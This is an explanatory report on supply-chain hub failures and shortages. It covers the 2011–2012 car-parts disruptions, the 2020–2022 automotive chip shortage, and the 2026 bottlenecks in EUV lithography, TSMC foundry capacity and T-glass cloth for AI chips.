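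Hitachi made more than half of the world's supply of air-flow sensors, a $90 part that engines need. The Los Angeles Times reported that the French carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, which usually kept ten days' stock, had to cut production when deliveries slowed.

Whether a factory stops also depends on how long its stocks last. Suppose a supplier is out of action for 60 days and its customers hold 20 days of stock. Customers with no substitute lose 40 days of production. If they can approve a substitute by day 30, they lose only 10. If approval takes 100 days, the original plant will be running again before they can use the substitute. Merck's German line also came too late, though it offered protection against future disasters.

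A list of parts at risk can be a poor guide to the eventual damage, as General Motors' experience shows. Three days after the earthquake, GM had identified 390 part numbers at risk. Sheffi and Lynn write that the total climbed for 11 weeks, to 5,850, because the company could not see its suppliers' suppliers or their stocks. Yet they conclude that the disaster had no meaningful effect on GM's production. GM did close a truck plant in Shreveport, Louisiana, for a week to save parts for more profitable models, but the shortage it was preparing for never came.

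The engineers who found and tested alternatives deserve some of the credit, so many of the 5,850 dangers may have been real. An earlier and more complete map would have given the engineers more time. To decide which parts to work on first, GM would also have needed to know how much stock of each remained and how long a replacement would take to approve.

### The Evonik explosion of 2012

On 31 March 2012, an explosion and fire at Evonik's chemical plant in Marl, Germany, killed two workers and stopped production of cyclododecatriene (CDT). Chemical companies turn CDT into laurolactam and then into nylon-12, or PA-12 (Evonik, *Fire at the CDT plant on the grounds of the Marl Chemicals*, 2012). Most of the world's cars had this plastic in their fuel and brake lines. Carmakers could not leave it out, so they had to replace it.

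Evonik made about 25% of the world's nylon-12 but about half of the world's CDT, according to Gardner Business Media. The Detroit Bureau reported that other nylon-12 producers also used Evonik's CDT. A parts maker could therefore buy nylon-12 from two competing companies and still depend on the plant at Marl for both, which is another example of the diamond structure.

Carmakers did not grasp the danger at once. About two weeks after the explosion, the head of the parts maker TI Automotive warned customers in a letter that suppliers might run short of nylon-12 within weeks (CHEManager, *Key Maker of Auto Resin May Be Out until Winter*, 2012). On 17 April the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, brought together more than 200 executives near Detroit. They wanted to find out how much nylon-12 was left and who could make more, to look for other materials or designs,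 and to recruit people to test and approve them (PlasticsToday, 2012). Better supply-chain records would have helped mainly with finding the remaining stock and other producers.

Testing was the hard part. Fuel lines have to keep polluting vapours in, and some have to withstand the alcohol in fuels such as E85. A carmaker that fitted an untested plastic risked lawsuits and warranty claims. AIAG's technical committees drafted one shortened set of tests so that suppliers would not have to put the same plastic through a full test programme for each carmaker. On 23 April eight vehicle makers, including Ford, GM, Chrysler, Honda and Volkswagen, backed the draft (AIAG, 2012). By 1 May the group had published interim guidelines for connectors and multi-layer tubing, according to AIAG's *STATEMENT* (2012). The committee expected to finish the guidelines for metal tube coatings in mid-May.

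Several companies already had materials to test. DuPont proposed other nylons and a related plastic. In a second notice, dated 30 April, Evonik offered customers four types of nylon that need no CDT and said the car industry was already using one such product. Michael Robinet, an analyst at IHS Automotive, had argued that any easy alternative would already be in use. Cost may partly explain why some were not. AIAG's David Lalain told Just Auto that the industry had quickly adopted many alternatives but some were more expensive.

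Sheffi and Lynn credit emergency design changes and hurried qualification with preventing factory shutdowns. The industry also had some luck. According to The Detroit Bureau, many suppliers were already working on substitutes before the explosion because of an earlier nylon-12 shortage. Japanese parts makers had other nylon-12 producers at home. Replacing a material that nobody had yet tried to replace might have taken much longer.

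The shared danger probably made cooperation easier, since no carmaker could expect to gain much by keeping a test method to itself. Sheffi and Lynn note that shared danger can also weaken the incentive to prepare, because a company worries less about a disruption that will hit its competitors too. The rebuilt CDT plant returned to full production less than a year after the explosion, according to Plastics Technology's *Evonik Resumes Full Production of Nylon 12*. Carmakers with only a few weeks' supply could not have waited that long.

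## The chip shortage of 2020–2022

Carmakers ran short of chips in 2021 even though most chip plants were working close to full capacity, whereas the parts shortages of 2011 and 2012 occurred because particular plants had stopped. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that the chip shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million light vehicles in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022. S&P compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimate of their planned production, so the totals depend partly on that estimate. The U.S. Department of Commerce put the 2021 shortfall at nearly 8 million cars.

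### How the shortage developed

As the pandemic spread in the first half of 2020, demand for cars fell by as much as 80% in Europe and 70% in China, and by more than 50% in the United States, according to *How long will the semiconductor crisis affect the traditional automotive sector* (Al Suwailem, Al Sadoon and Dua). The market research firm IHS Markit reported in December 2020 that carmakers and tier-1 suppliers had run down their stocks, and that the companies that sold them chips had cancelled orders at foundries.

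The foundry TSMC did not see its car customers cut their demand until the third quarter of 2020, according to SVMI's *Auto industry chip shortages reflect wider shortfall* (2021). By then carmakers were starting to recover. In September 2020 Toyota built 11.7% more vehicles worldwide than a year earlier, a record for that month. The cuts probably reached TSMC late because orders pass through several firms first.

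Electronics makers took the capacity the car industry had given up. People working from home were buying laptops, tablets and wireless routers, and manufacturers were launching 5G phones and two new game consoles, the PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series X. Some companies were also hoarding chips. In *Understanding Systemic Disruption from the Covid-19-induced Semiconductor Shortage for the Auto Industry*, Ramani, Ghosh and Sodhi (2022) analysed 209 news articles and traced the hoarding to American trade restrictions on Chinese firms such as Huawei, which made others fear further sanctions.

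Car-chip orders rebounded in the fourth quarter of 2020, when the foundries had little capacity left. A chip takes about five to eight months to arrive after it is ordered, according to *The "Semiconductor Crisis" as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Frieske and Stieler, 2022). Even if a foundry had accepted an order immediately in October 2020, the chips would have arrived between March and June 2021. S&P Global Mobility says the normal wait from order to shipment is shorter, at three to four months, but grew to a year or longer in 2021 and 2022.

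Long waits encourage buyers to order more than they need. Suppose a supplier needs 100,000 chips and expects to get only half of what it orders, so it orders 200,000. If every buyer does the same, the foundry receives orders for twice the real demand and cannot tell which are genuine. IHS Markit warned in December 2020 that such panic ordering was the main danger, and Ramani and colleagues list over-ordering among the causes that prolonged the shortage.

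Even so, IHS Markit expected only a few isolated shortages of popular vehicles, such as American pickups. Chip suppliers had told its analysts that they could meet the car industry's needs in 2021. The suppliers were badly wrong, even though they were closer to the chip plants than any carmaker was.

### Why older chips ran short

Chipmakers classify their production processes by node, a size in nanometres (billionths of a metre) that gets smaller with each generation. The most advanced are below 10 nanometres. Cars mostly use chips from older processes, which are cheap and reliable. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported shortages of microcontrollers, including those made at 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nanometres. Some analog chips, which manage power and radio signals, and optical chips for sensors were also scarce.

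A chip plant takes at least two years to build, and perhaps another two or three before it produces an acceptable share of working chips. Demand for older chips has tended to rise and fall, so a company that starts building during a shortage may open its plant after the shortage has ended. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) explains that even an older type of plant has to run nearly full to recover its cost. Manufacturers were more confident that demand for the newest chips would keep growing, so they invested in those.

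Equipment was another obstacle. Many older plants use silicon wafers 200 millimetres across, and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021) notes that machines for this size were no longer readily available. Foundries also suspected that some of the new demand came from duplicate orders, and hesitated to expand without commitments from customers. One chip supplier, Microchip, gave priority to customers who placed 12 months of non-cancellable orders. Customers had previously been able to cancel up to 90 days ahead.

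Chip companies had committed $382 billion to new capacity by late 2021, but the Congressional Research Service cites an IHS Markit estimate that only 6% of it, or about $23 billion, would help with the older chips that cars need.

Carmakers had little bargaining power with the foundries. Car chips brought in 42% to 48% of revenue at Infineon, NXP and Renesas in 2020, so these companies had good reason to serve carmakers well. At TSMC, the share was only 3%. When Infineon, NXP or Renesas needed a foundry, they had to compete for capacity with phone and computer chip companies, which bought far more and brought the foundries higher profits.

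### Two fires and a freeze

On 20 October 2020 a fire broke out at a plant in Nobeoka, Japan, where Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM) made chips for audio equipment, including car audio and navigation systems. The fire department declared it out on 24 October, according to Evertiq's *AKM is looking to solve supply issues following the fire* (2021). Frieske and Stieler say the production lines closed for about 12 months. The closure may have lasted longer, since AKM had still not decided whether to rebuild when it finished investigating the fire, according to Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020*. The plant's entire output was lost, and AKM moved what production it could to other manufacturers. One of them was Renesas, which had room on a 200-millimetre line at Naka, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by the trade site SemiMedia in January 2021.

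In February 2021 a winter storm cut off electricity, gas and water to chip plants in Austin, Texas. According to NXP, a short power cut can stop a plant for weeks. Even a planned shutdown takes about a week, and restarting takes another two. NXP had to stop both its Austin plants without preparation, and the cold made pipes burst and ruined parts of the ventilation system. Staff then had to test almost 1,000 machines in each plant. NXP lost about a month of wafer production at the two plants and expected the stoppage to affect about $100 million of revenue in the second quarter.

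A stoppage at Samsung's Austin plant affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, according to *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021). The plant was back at 90% of production by 31 March.

The third accident was at Naka, the Renesas site that the 2011 earthquake had stopped. Early on 19 March 2021, a plating machine caught fire in the building that processed 300-millimetre wafers. The fire burned about 5% of the clean room on one floor and 11 machines, roughly 2% of the building's equipment, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). Production stopped throughout the building because the wafers had to pass through both that floor and the one above. The 200-millimetre line, where Renesas had agreed to make AKM's chips, was in another building and kept working.

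Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) reported that production restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire, at just under 10% of capacity. The company hoped to reach full capacity by the end of May but took until 24 June, 97 days after the fire. It expected shipments to recover around the third week of July, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021). If capacity rose steadily from 10% to 100% between 17 April and 24 June, the building lost about two months of output in total. At Renesas' estimate of 17 billion yen per month of stoppage, that would be about 34 billion yen, before subtracting the value of any replacement chips made elsewhere.

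After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas aimed to be able to restart within a month of another disaster. It barely met that goal after the 2021 fire, even though the fire did much less damage than the earthquake. The company was still much better prepared than in 2011, because other Renesas plants or outside foundries could make about two-thirds of the building's products. But demand was so high that these plants could not immediately take on all the work.

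### The Commerce Department's survey

In September 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked chip producers and users about their supply problems. More than 150 companies answered, including nearly all the major chipmakers and the major carmakers. The results, published in January 2022, showed that buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The department pointed out that a two- or three-week stoppage at a foreign chip plant could therefore close an American factory.

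Respondents said the main bottleneck was wafer production, the stage at which plants build the circuits. Some also reported shortages of materials or of capacity to assemble, test and package chips. Median demand for the chips that buyers listed was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Chip plants had been running above 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, so they could produce little more. Respondents did not expect the shortage to end within six months.

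The inventory figure is less reliable than the number of respondents suggests, because it comes from only 25 chip users (Knight, 2022, *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*). The survey was voluntary, and the department told reporters that a few answers had been inadequate (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). The department also used the results to support its request to Congress for $52 billion for American chip production. Still, many of the companies that named wafer capacity as the bottleneck had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, and the high rate of plant use supports their answer.

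### What carmakers could not see

Carmakers traditionally knew little about risks beyond their tier-1 suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. A carmaker could buy control units from several tier-1 suppliers, which bought chips from NXP, Infineon and Renesas, and still depend on one foundry for many of those chips. This is the same diamond structure as in 2011, but the narrow point is one tier further upstream, at a foundry rather than at the chip company's own plant.

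The Congressional Research Service's estimate that TSMC made 70% of the processors for cars' electronic control units is probably too high. A Taiwanese research institute quoted in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC accounts for 70% of global contract MCU production* (2021) gave the same percentage, but only for the car microcontrollers that chip companies outsource. If they outsourced half of all car microcontrollers, for example, TSMC would make 35% of the total. It would still be a hub, with a larger share than Naka's 20% in 2010.

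Samsung's Austin plant was a smaller shared foundry. Evertiq reported during the storm that the plant made car chips for both Tesla and Renesas. A Renesas customer that had prepared for another disaster at Naka might not have known that some Renesas chips came from Texas.

The Department of Commerce found that chip producers often lacked clear information about demand, while buyers did not always know where their chips came from. A carmaker that cancelled orders in spring 2020 could easily assume it would get the same capacity back when it reordered. To recognize the risk, its planners would have needed to know which foundries made their chips and how quickly phone and console companies were taking the capacity it had given up.

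### A hub failure or a general shortage?

In a hub failure, one plant stops and buyers cannot use the spare capacity at other plants, because those plants make a different product or have not been qualified as suppliers. In a general shortage, the other plants have no spare capacity. A second source helps in a hub failure, but in a general shortage it mainly lets one buyer take chips that another would have had.

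The 2021 shortage was arguably a hub failure. TSMC did much of the contract production of car chips, and, as in 2011, carmakers could not easily switch to another company's microcontrollers. IHS Markit noted that memory, power chips and simple logic chips, by contrast, usually have several qualified suppliers. With less than five days of stock, a factory could also stop after quite a small accident. The Naka fire destroyed or damaged only 23 machines but affected car-chip deliveries for about four months.

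But TSMC did not stop, and the three accidents were too small to explain the scale of the shortage. Evertiq reported an estimate that the Texas storm would impair 1–2% of the world's foundry capacity for 300-millimetre wafers. Even 2% for six weeks is about 0.2% of a year's capacity. The timing of the accidents does not fit either. Bosch, Continental and Volkswagen were already warning of shortages in December 2020, before the Texas freeze and the Naka fire, and carmakers still lost 3 million vehicles in 2022, long after Naka had recovered. The AKM fire came earlier but affected a narrower group of chips.

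S&P Global Mobility describes shortages of several types of chip at virtually all suppliers. Before the pandemic, shortages had usually affected one type of component or one supplier. Al Suwailem and colleagues estimate that chip demand grew by about 17% a year between 2020 and 2022, while manufacturing capacity grew by 6%. The demand figure may be too high, since the Department of Commerce's respondents reported a rise of up to 17% over the full two years, but both sources report a gap between demand and capacity.

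The shortage was therefore mainly a general one, and the accidents made it worse. The car industry suffered so much partly because it depended on a few foundries, where it was a small customer and had given up its place in the queue. It also could not redesign its products around whatever chips were available. Renesas's experience at Naka in 2021 supports the view that the shortage was general. Unlike in 2011, the company had alternative plants for most of the stopped products, but those plants were busy.

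A better map would have helped an individual carmaker in 2020. Its planners might have kept their orders or built stocks, as Toyota had done since 2011. But if every carmaker had done so, the foundries would still have had too little capacity, and makers of phones, consoles and computers would have borne more of the shortage. Only more production, or products that needed fewer scarce chips, could have reduced the total shortfall.

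### Whether manufacturers could trace their chips by 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began surveying how American companies used older types of chip. It published the results that December in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. The bureau received data from 97 companies that put chips into their products, with combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion. When it asked whether any of those chips came from Chinese-owned foundries, 44% of the companies could not tell, 38% said yes and 17% said no.

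The 44% probably understates how many companies could not name their chips' manufacturers, because the question was only about Chinese ownership. A company could answer yes after tracing a single chip, but to answer no it had to rule out Chinese foundries for every chip it used. The average car in the survey contained more than 1,700 chips. For defence products that contained or probably contained chips from Chinese foundries, respondents could identify the foundry in only 23% of cases.

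Companies had trouble tracing chips even when they took their own products apart. A chip often carries the name of the company that designed it and may not show who manufactured it or where. Many companies buy chips through distributors or inside finished components, and some suppliers treat the details as confidential. Respondents had full or fairly high confidence in their knowledge of chip content for just under a third of their products.

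The bureau estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made only 2.8% of the chips in respondents' products, but that about two-thirds of the products, by revenue, contained or probably contained at least one such chip. A small share can still matter if a product cannot work without the chip. The bureau also surveyed 22 chip suppliers, which said that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips they sourced from Chinese-owned foundries. For another 41%, they were already using other foundries too.

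The shortage did not end the reluctance to build older types of plant. In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported that many companies that design chips but do not make them feared that low investment in such foundries outside China would leave supply short again as demand grew.

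## Lithography machines and leading-edge chip foundries

Many manufacturers cannot name the plants that make their older chips, but this is rarely a problem with the newest ones. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the advanced processors that other companies design, including the chips that train and run AI systems. It prints their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Both hubs are well known, but some of the firms further upstream are much less so. In 2026, makers of AI chips ran short of a special glass cloth that comes almost entirely from one Japanese company.

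### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A chip plant builds a chip in layers. For each patterned layer, it coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, develops it and etches the pattern into the material underneath. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, the smallest feature a machine can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

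smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ depends on the optical settings and the process. Suppose k₁ is 0.3. The best machines of the previous type, which use 193-nanometre deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and an aperture of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a standard EUV machine reaches about 12 nanometres with an aperture of only 0.33. ASML's newest type, High-NA, has an aperture of 0.55 and reaches about 7 nanometres.

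EUV light is hard to produce. Inside the machine, a generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second into a vacuum chamber. Each droplet is about a third as wide as a human hair, and a laser hits it twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and the second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects.

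Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the lithography machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum and reflects roughly 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% remains (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), which is one reason the machine needs a powerful laser. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, then shrink the reflected image and focus it on the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next chip. ASML's current standard model can process 220 wafers an hour.

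### Why only ASML sells these machines

The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon still compete with ASML in DUV machines. Both also worked on EUV, but neither brought a machine to volume production. ASML introduced its current series of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. It describes its latest light source as the result of 25 years of engineering. In 2025, it spent €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products.

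The market is also very small in unit terms. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 standard and four High-NA, up from a total of 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Recorded sales can lag shipments because ASML sometimes delivers a machine before final testing and counts the sale only when the customer accepts it. A competitor that immediately won half the market would have to recover decades of development costs from sales of 24 machines a year.

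A standard EUV machine costs €170–200 million and a High-NA machine about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The price range for standard machines is probably out of date. The technology site Tom's Hardware puts ASML's 2025 revenue from EUV machines at €11.6 billion. If the four High-NA machines sold for €350 million each, the other 44 sold for an average of about €230 million.

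ASML is expanding, but not fast enough for its customers. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. In October it warned that its planned supply would still not fully meet demand in either year, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026). Printing capacity is growing somewhat faster than the number of machines, because the current standard model processes 37% more wafers per hour than its predecessor and ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own.

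### Zeiss, Trumpf and the suppliers below them

ASML's 5,100 suppliers provide about 80% of the materials and parts for its products. ASML acknowledges that many of its components come from one or a few suppliers, especially for EUV machines, whose parts are so specialised that a second supplier often makes no economic sense. In many cases, it calls its approach "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that one company makes the part while another keeps the ability to make it.

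ASML's most important supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT, part of the German optics group Zeiss. It is the sole supplier of ASML's mirrors, lenses and other critical optics, under an exclusive agreement, and its capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build. If Zeiss ended the relationship or could not make optics for a long period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Like most of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss has only a few factories. A chip designer that depends on TSMC therefore also depends on ASML and, through it, on Zeiss.

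The laser that hits the tin droplets also has only one supplier, Trumpf, a German family-owned maker of machine tools and lasers. Each laser system has more than 450,000 components. Zeiss and Trumpf are well known within the industry, and ASML explains its dependence on Zeiss to its shareholders every year. Outsiders can find out much less about who supplies Zeiss and Trumpf, and any of those suppliers could also be a sole source.

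ASML does look further upstream for some materials. In early 2024 it began preparing for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, concentrating on the magnets in its machines. China introduced new controls in 2025, then suspended some of them until 10 November 2026. In its annual report, ASML said the controls had so far had no material effect on customers. The company recognised a dependence several tiers up before it caused a stoppage, but the suspension meant its preparations were not fully tested.

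A stoppage at Zeiss would affect chip production much more slowly than the 2011 stoppage at Renesas's Naka plant affected car production. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If new machines stopped arriving, chip plants could not expand, but they could maintain most of their current output as long as they had spare parts and technicians. A stoppage at a materials supplier, by contrast, would reduce output as soon as stocks ran out.

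### Why a chip design is hard to move

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple design processors but have no chip plants of their own. A design starts as a description of what the circuits should do, which engineers can use at any foundry, but the physical layout works with only one manufacturing process.

Before designers begin the layout, the foundry gives them a process design kit, a confidential set of rules and models for its manufacturing process. The rules specify, for example, how close together wires can run, and the models predict how fast a transistor will switch. Designers assemble most of the chip from libraries of small, ready-made circuits that fit the process. They also license larger blocks, such as connections to memory, from companies that have tested them on the same process.

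To change foundries, a chip designer has to go back to the functional description and repeat most of the later work. The designer must create a new layout from different libraries, find replacements for the licensed blocks, and recheck the chip's speed, power use and heat. New masks, test chips and another round of qualification follow. This usually takes more than a year, and by then the company may be preparing the next generation of the chip.

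A company can use two foundries for the same processor, as Apple did in 2015 when it bought the A9 for that year's iPhones from both Samsung and TSMC. The A9 needed two layouts, and the TSMC version was slightly larger. Apple sold enough iPhones to justify the extra cost, which might not be worthwhile for a company with lower sales.

If production of a processor moved from TSMC to Samsung, its users could keep the same software, unlike a carmaker replacing a Renesas microcontroller. The company that designs the chip would do most of the work, and its customers might notice only the delay.

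### TSMC's share and the alternatives

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Focus Taiwan reported earlier that year that TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, when Samsung was second with 7.2%. Counterpoint Research, another research firm, puts TSMC's share at 73% for the first quarter of 2026.

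These are shares of revenue, and advanced chips cost more to make, so TSMC's share of wafers is probably lower. The figures also leave out most of the chips that companies make for themselves. The research firm IDC uses a wider definition of the market that includes such companies, and its analyst Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% of it in 2026.

TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is less certain. An often-repeated figure of about 90% comes from an estimate of Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2019, which is too old to describe the market in 2026. TSMC's share of advanced work for outside customers is probably well above its 72.5% share of all foundry work, because that total includes older chips, for which it has many more competitors. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all rely on it for AI chips. TSMC has raised its target for 3-nanometre production to 165,000 wafers a month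 and its prices by more than 5%, according to Zeng, so its customers evidently had few better options.

Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The Intel and Samsung products, Panther Lake and Exynos 2600, are good evidence that TSMC has technical rivals. They are weaker evidence that Nvidia could get large numbers of its own chips from those rivals, because each company designed its product for its own process. Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung is still mainly working on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A low yield raises the cost of each working chip and reduces the number a customer can get.

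A customer that changed foundries might also have to change how it packages its chips. Many AI processors use TSMC's CoWoS technology, which connects the processor and stacks of memory side by side in one package. TSMC plans to raise its CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month, and Zeng reports that some orders are already spilling over to other packaging companies.

TSMC's plants outside Taiwan offer a different kind of protection. The company has made 4-nanometre chips in volume in Arizona since late 2024, and a designer can use the same process there without a new layout. The Arizona site could therefore supply some chips after an earthquake in Taiwan. But its output is only a fraction of Taiwan's, and it would not help a customer whose problem was TSMC's prices or a shortage of EUV machines.

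China has the strongest reason to replace both companies. ASML needs an export licence to sell EUV machines and has never delivered one to a Chinese customer. The Chinese foundry SMIC has instead used DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips, printing a single layer in several exposures. This takes more masks and steps, and each added exposure can introduce errors. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. SMIC is still growing, and was the third-largest foundry in the second quarter of 2026.

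TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC narrowed the gap with Samsung in the second quarter of 2026 and that the combined revenue of the ten largest foundries rose 11.5%. Counterpoint Research attributes SMIC's growth to Chinese demand and to overseas orders that other foundries could not take. Neither source says SMIC has a process that could replace TSMC's newest ones.

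### The film and cloth under an AI chip

A finished processor sits on a substrate, a small board similar to those made with the BT resin that ran short in 2011. Manufacturers make the substrate's core from resin-soaked glass cloth, then add layers of copper wiring on both sides, with insulating film between the layers.

The standard film for high-performance chips is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), made by a Japanese company better known for seasonings. Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the market, according to James's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (2026). The most sought-after cloth is T-glass, which expands very little when heated and so helps keep the package from warping. Another Japanese company, Nitto Boseki (Nittobo), controls about 90% of the T-glass market, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026).

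Nittobo is roughly a tier 4 supplier to Nvidia. It sells cloth to companies that add resin and sell the resulting sheets to substrate makers, which supply the companies that package the chips. Google and Amazon have made themselves less dependent on Nvidia by designing their own AI chips, but they need the same cloth. The result is another diamond structure, with competing chip designers at the top and one weaver further upstream.

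Demand for the cloth can grow much faster than the number of chips. Tom's Hardware lists the interposer, the layer that connects the chips in a package, as 814 square millimetres for Nvidia's Hopper generation and 1,700 for its successor, Blackwell. The Hopper figure is the area of the processor itself, but the trend is the same either way. According to TrendForce, manufacturers were also doubling the T-glass in the core of their substrates to stiffen them. Doubling both a substrate's area and its cloth per square centimetre quadruples the cloth needed for each chip. TrendForce expects Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, to need even larger substrates with even more layers.

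### When buyers noticed the shortage

TrendForce warned of a severe T-glass shortage before 2026 and named Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon among Nittobo's customers. By January 2026, Apple, AMD and Nvidia had sent staff to Japan to look for more T-glass, without success, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by 9to5Mac. Tom's Hardware lists Apple among the companies that foresaw the shortage.

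Apple was an early user of T-glass, according to iClarified's *Apple Races to Secure Critical 'Glass Cloth' Supply for 2026 Devices* (2026). A map of Apple's suppliers would have shown its dependence on Nittobo, but not how much cloth AI companies were about to order. By the time buyers arrived in Japan, they knew they needed Nittobo, but it had no more cloth to sell. Carmakers had likewise failed to foresee other buyers' demand when they cancelled chip orders in 2020.

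The shortage lasted through the year. In June, Wang (2026) reported in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* that Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth, were both short of capacity. In November, Nittobo announced that it would invest another 20 billion yen ($127 million) to raise its T-glass capacity to 3.6 times the 2025 level by the 2029 financial year, according to Li (2026) in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. That is growth of about 38% a year. The new investment, which is only part of the total cost, is less than the price of one EUV machine.

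Time was therefore a greater obstacle than money. TrendForce first expected Nittobo's expansion to reach the market in 2026, but later in the year put the earliest date for new capacity at mid-2027. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) ("AI drives demand for high-end glass cloth") lists the difficulties: getting the glass formula right, drawing the molten glass into fine fibres, weaving them into very thin cloth, and then getting customers' approval. The Taiwanese companies Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are trying to become second sources, but their new production lines will help only once enough of the cloth is good and customers have qualified it.

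Nittobo's expansion includes a plant in Fukushima, the prefecture where the 2011 earthquake stopped Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's BT resin plant. A single earthquake may therefore disrupt both supplies for a buyer that uses Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's resin and Nittobo's cloth. Nittobo is also adding capacity in Taiwan, which should reduce this risk, although Taiwan is also prone to earthquakes.

The evidence of a shortage is weaker for Ajinomoto's film. Wang (2026), in *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs*, described the film in June as a pressure point, and Uko (2026), in *The ABF substrate data center roadmap*, reported in September that growing demand and larger packages were creating bottlenecks. Counterpoint Research estimated a shortfall of about 20% in finished substrates, with no entirely new plants until 2027. A lack of cloth or of substrate factories could explain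 that shortfall even if there was enough film.

Chinese customers may have had a more immediate problem. James reports that Ajinomoto told them it would cut their supply of film by 30%. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. If Ajinomoto supplies the other 95%, the cut would remove 28.5% of China's supply, and Chinese producers would have to increase their output almost sevenfold to replace it. The reported cut followed Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports, but the timing alone does not show that it was a response. A film shortage could also have forced Ajinomoto to cut supply.

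### Other shortages behind the AI boom

By the middle of 2026 the shortages had spread well beyond packaging. *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) lists power chips, industrial gases, valves and ceramic parts for chipmaking machines among the "once less-visible parts" whose suppliers had gained bargaining power. AI servers use three to ten times as many capacitors (small components that help regulate electricity) as ordinary servers. Murata, the largest maker of one common type, planned to raise its capacitor prices for AI servers and high-end car electronics by 10–40% from July. The head of the supplier Topco Scientific, interviewed in August for *Rising material costs and FOUP shortages threaten semiconductor supply chains* (Liu, 2026), said that the sealed boxes that carry wafers around a chip plant were also scarce.

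Most of these parts have several makers, so their shortages look more like the general chip shortage of 2021 than a hub failure. Indium phosphide is closer to a hub. Manufacturers use wafers of this compound to make many of the lasers and other optical chips that carry data between AI servers. Three companies, Sumitomo Electric, AXT and JX Metals, have more than 90% of the market, according to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026).

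The two Japanese suppliers and the American one, AXT, may all depend on Chinese export policy, which has covered indium phosphide since February 2025. A buyer that looked only at company names would miss this. AXT makes all its wafers in China, through its subsidiary Beijing Tongmei, and needs Chinese permission to export them. The Japanese companies that purify indium to the necessary grade also get almost all their raw indium from China.

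Zhou's figures for the size of the shortage need more caution. They are second-hand industry estimates, which put 2025 demand at 2 million wafers, in two-inch equivalents, against a capacity of 600,000. If customers really needed more than three times what the industry could make, much of the equipment that uses these chips could not have been built. Some of the demand probably consists of forecasts or duplicate orders, as it did in the car-chip shortage.

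### Why well-known hubs remain

ASML's and TSMC's positions have been public for years, and governments and competitors have had the time and motive to create alternatives. Yet TSMC's share has grown since 2024, and ASML still has no competitor in EUV. Nittobo's position became widely known only when its glass cloth ran short, and within months several companies were working on a substitute. Nittobo may well be the first of the three to lose its dominance, because weaving a new glass cloth is difficult but much easier than building an EUV machine.

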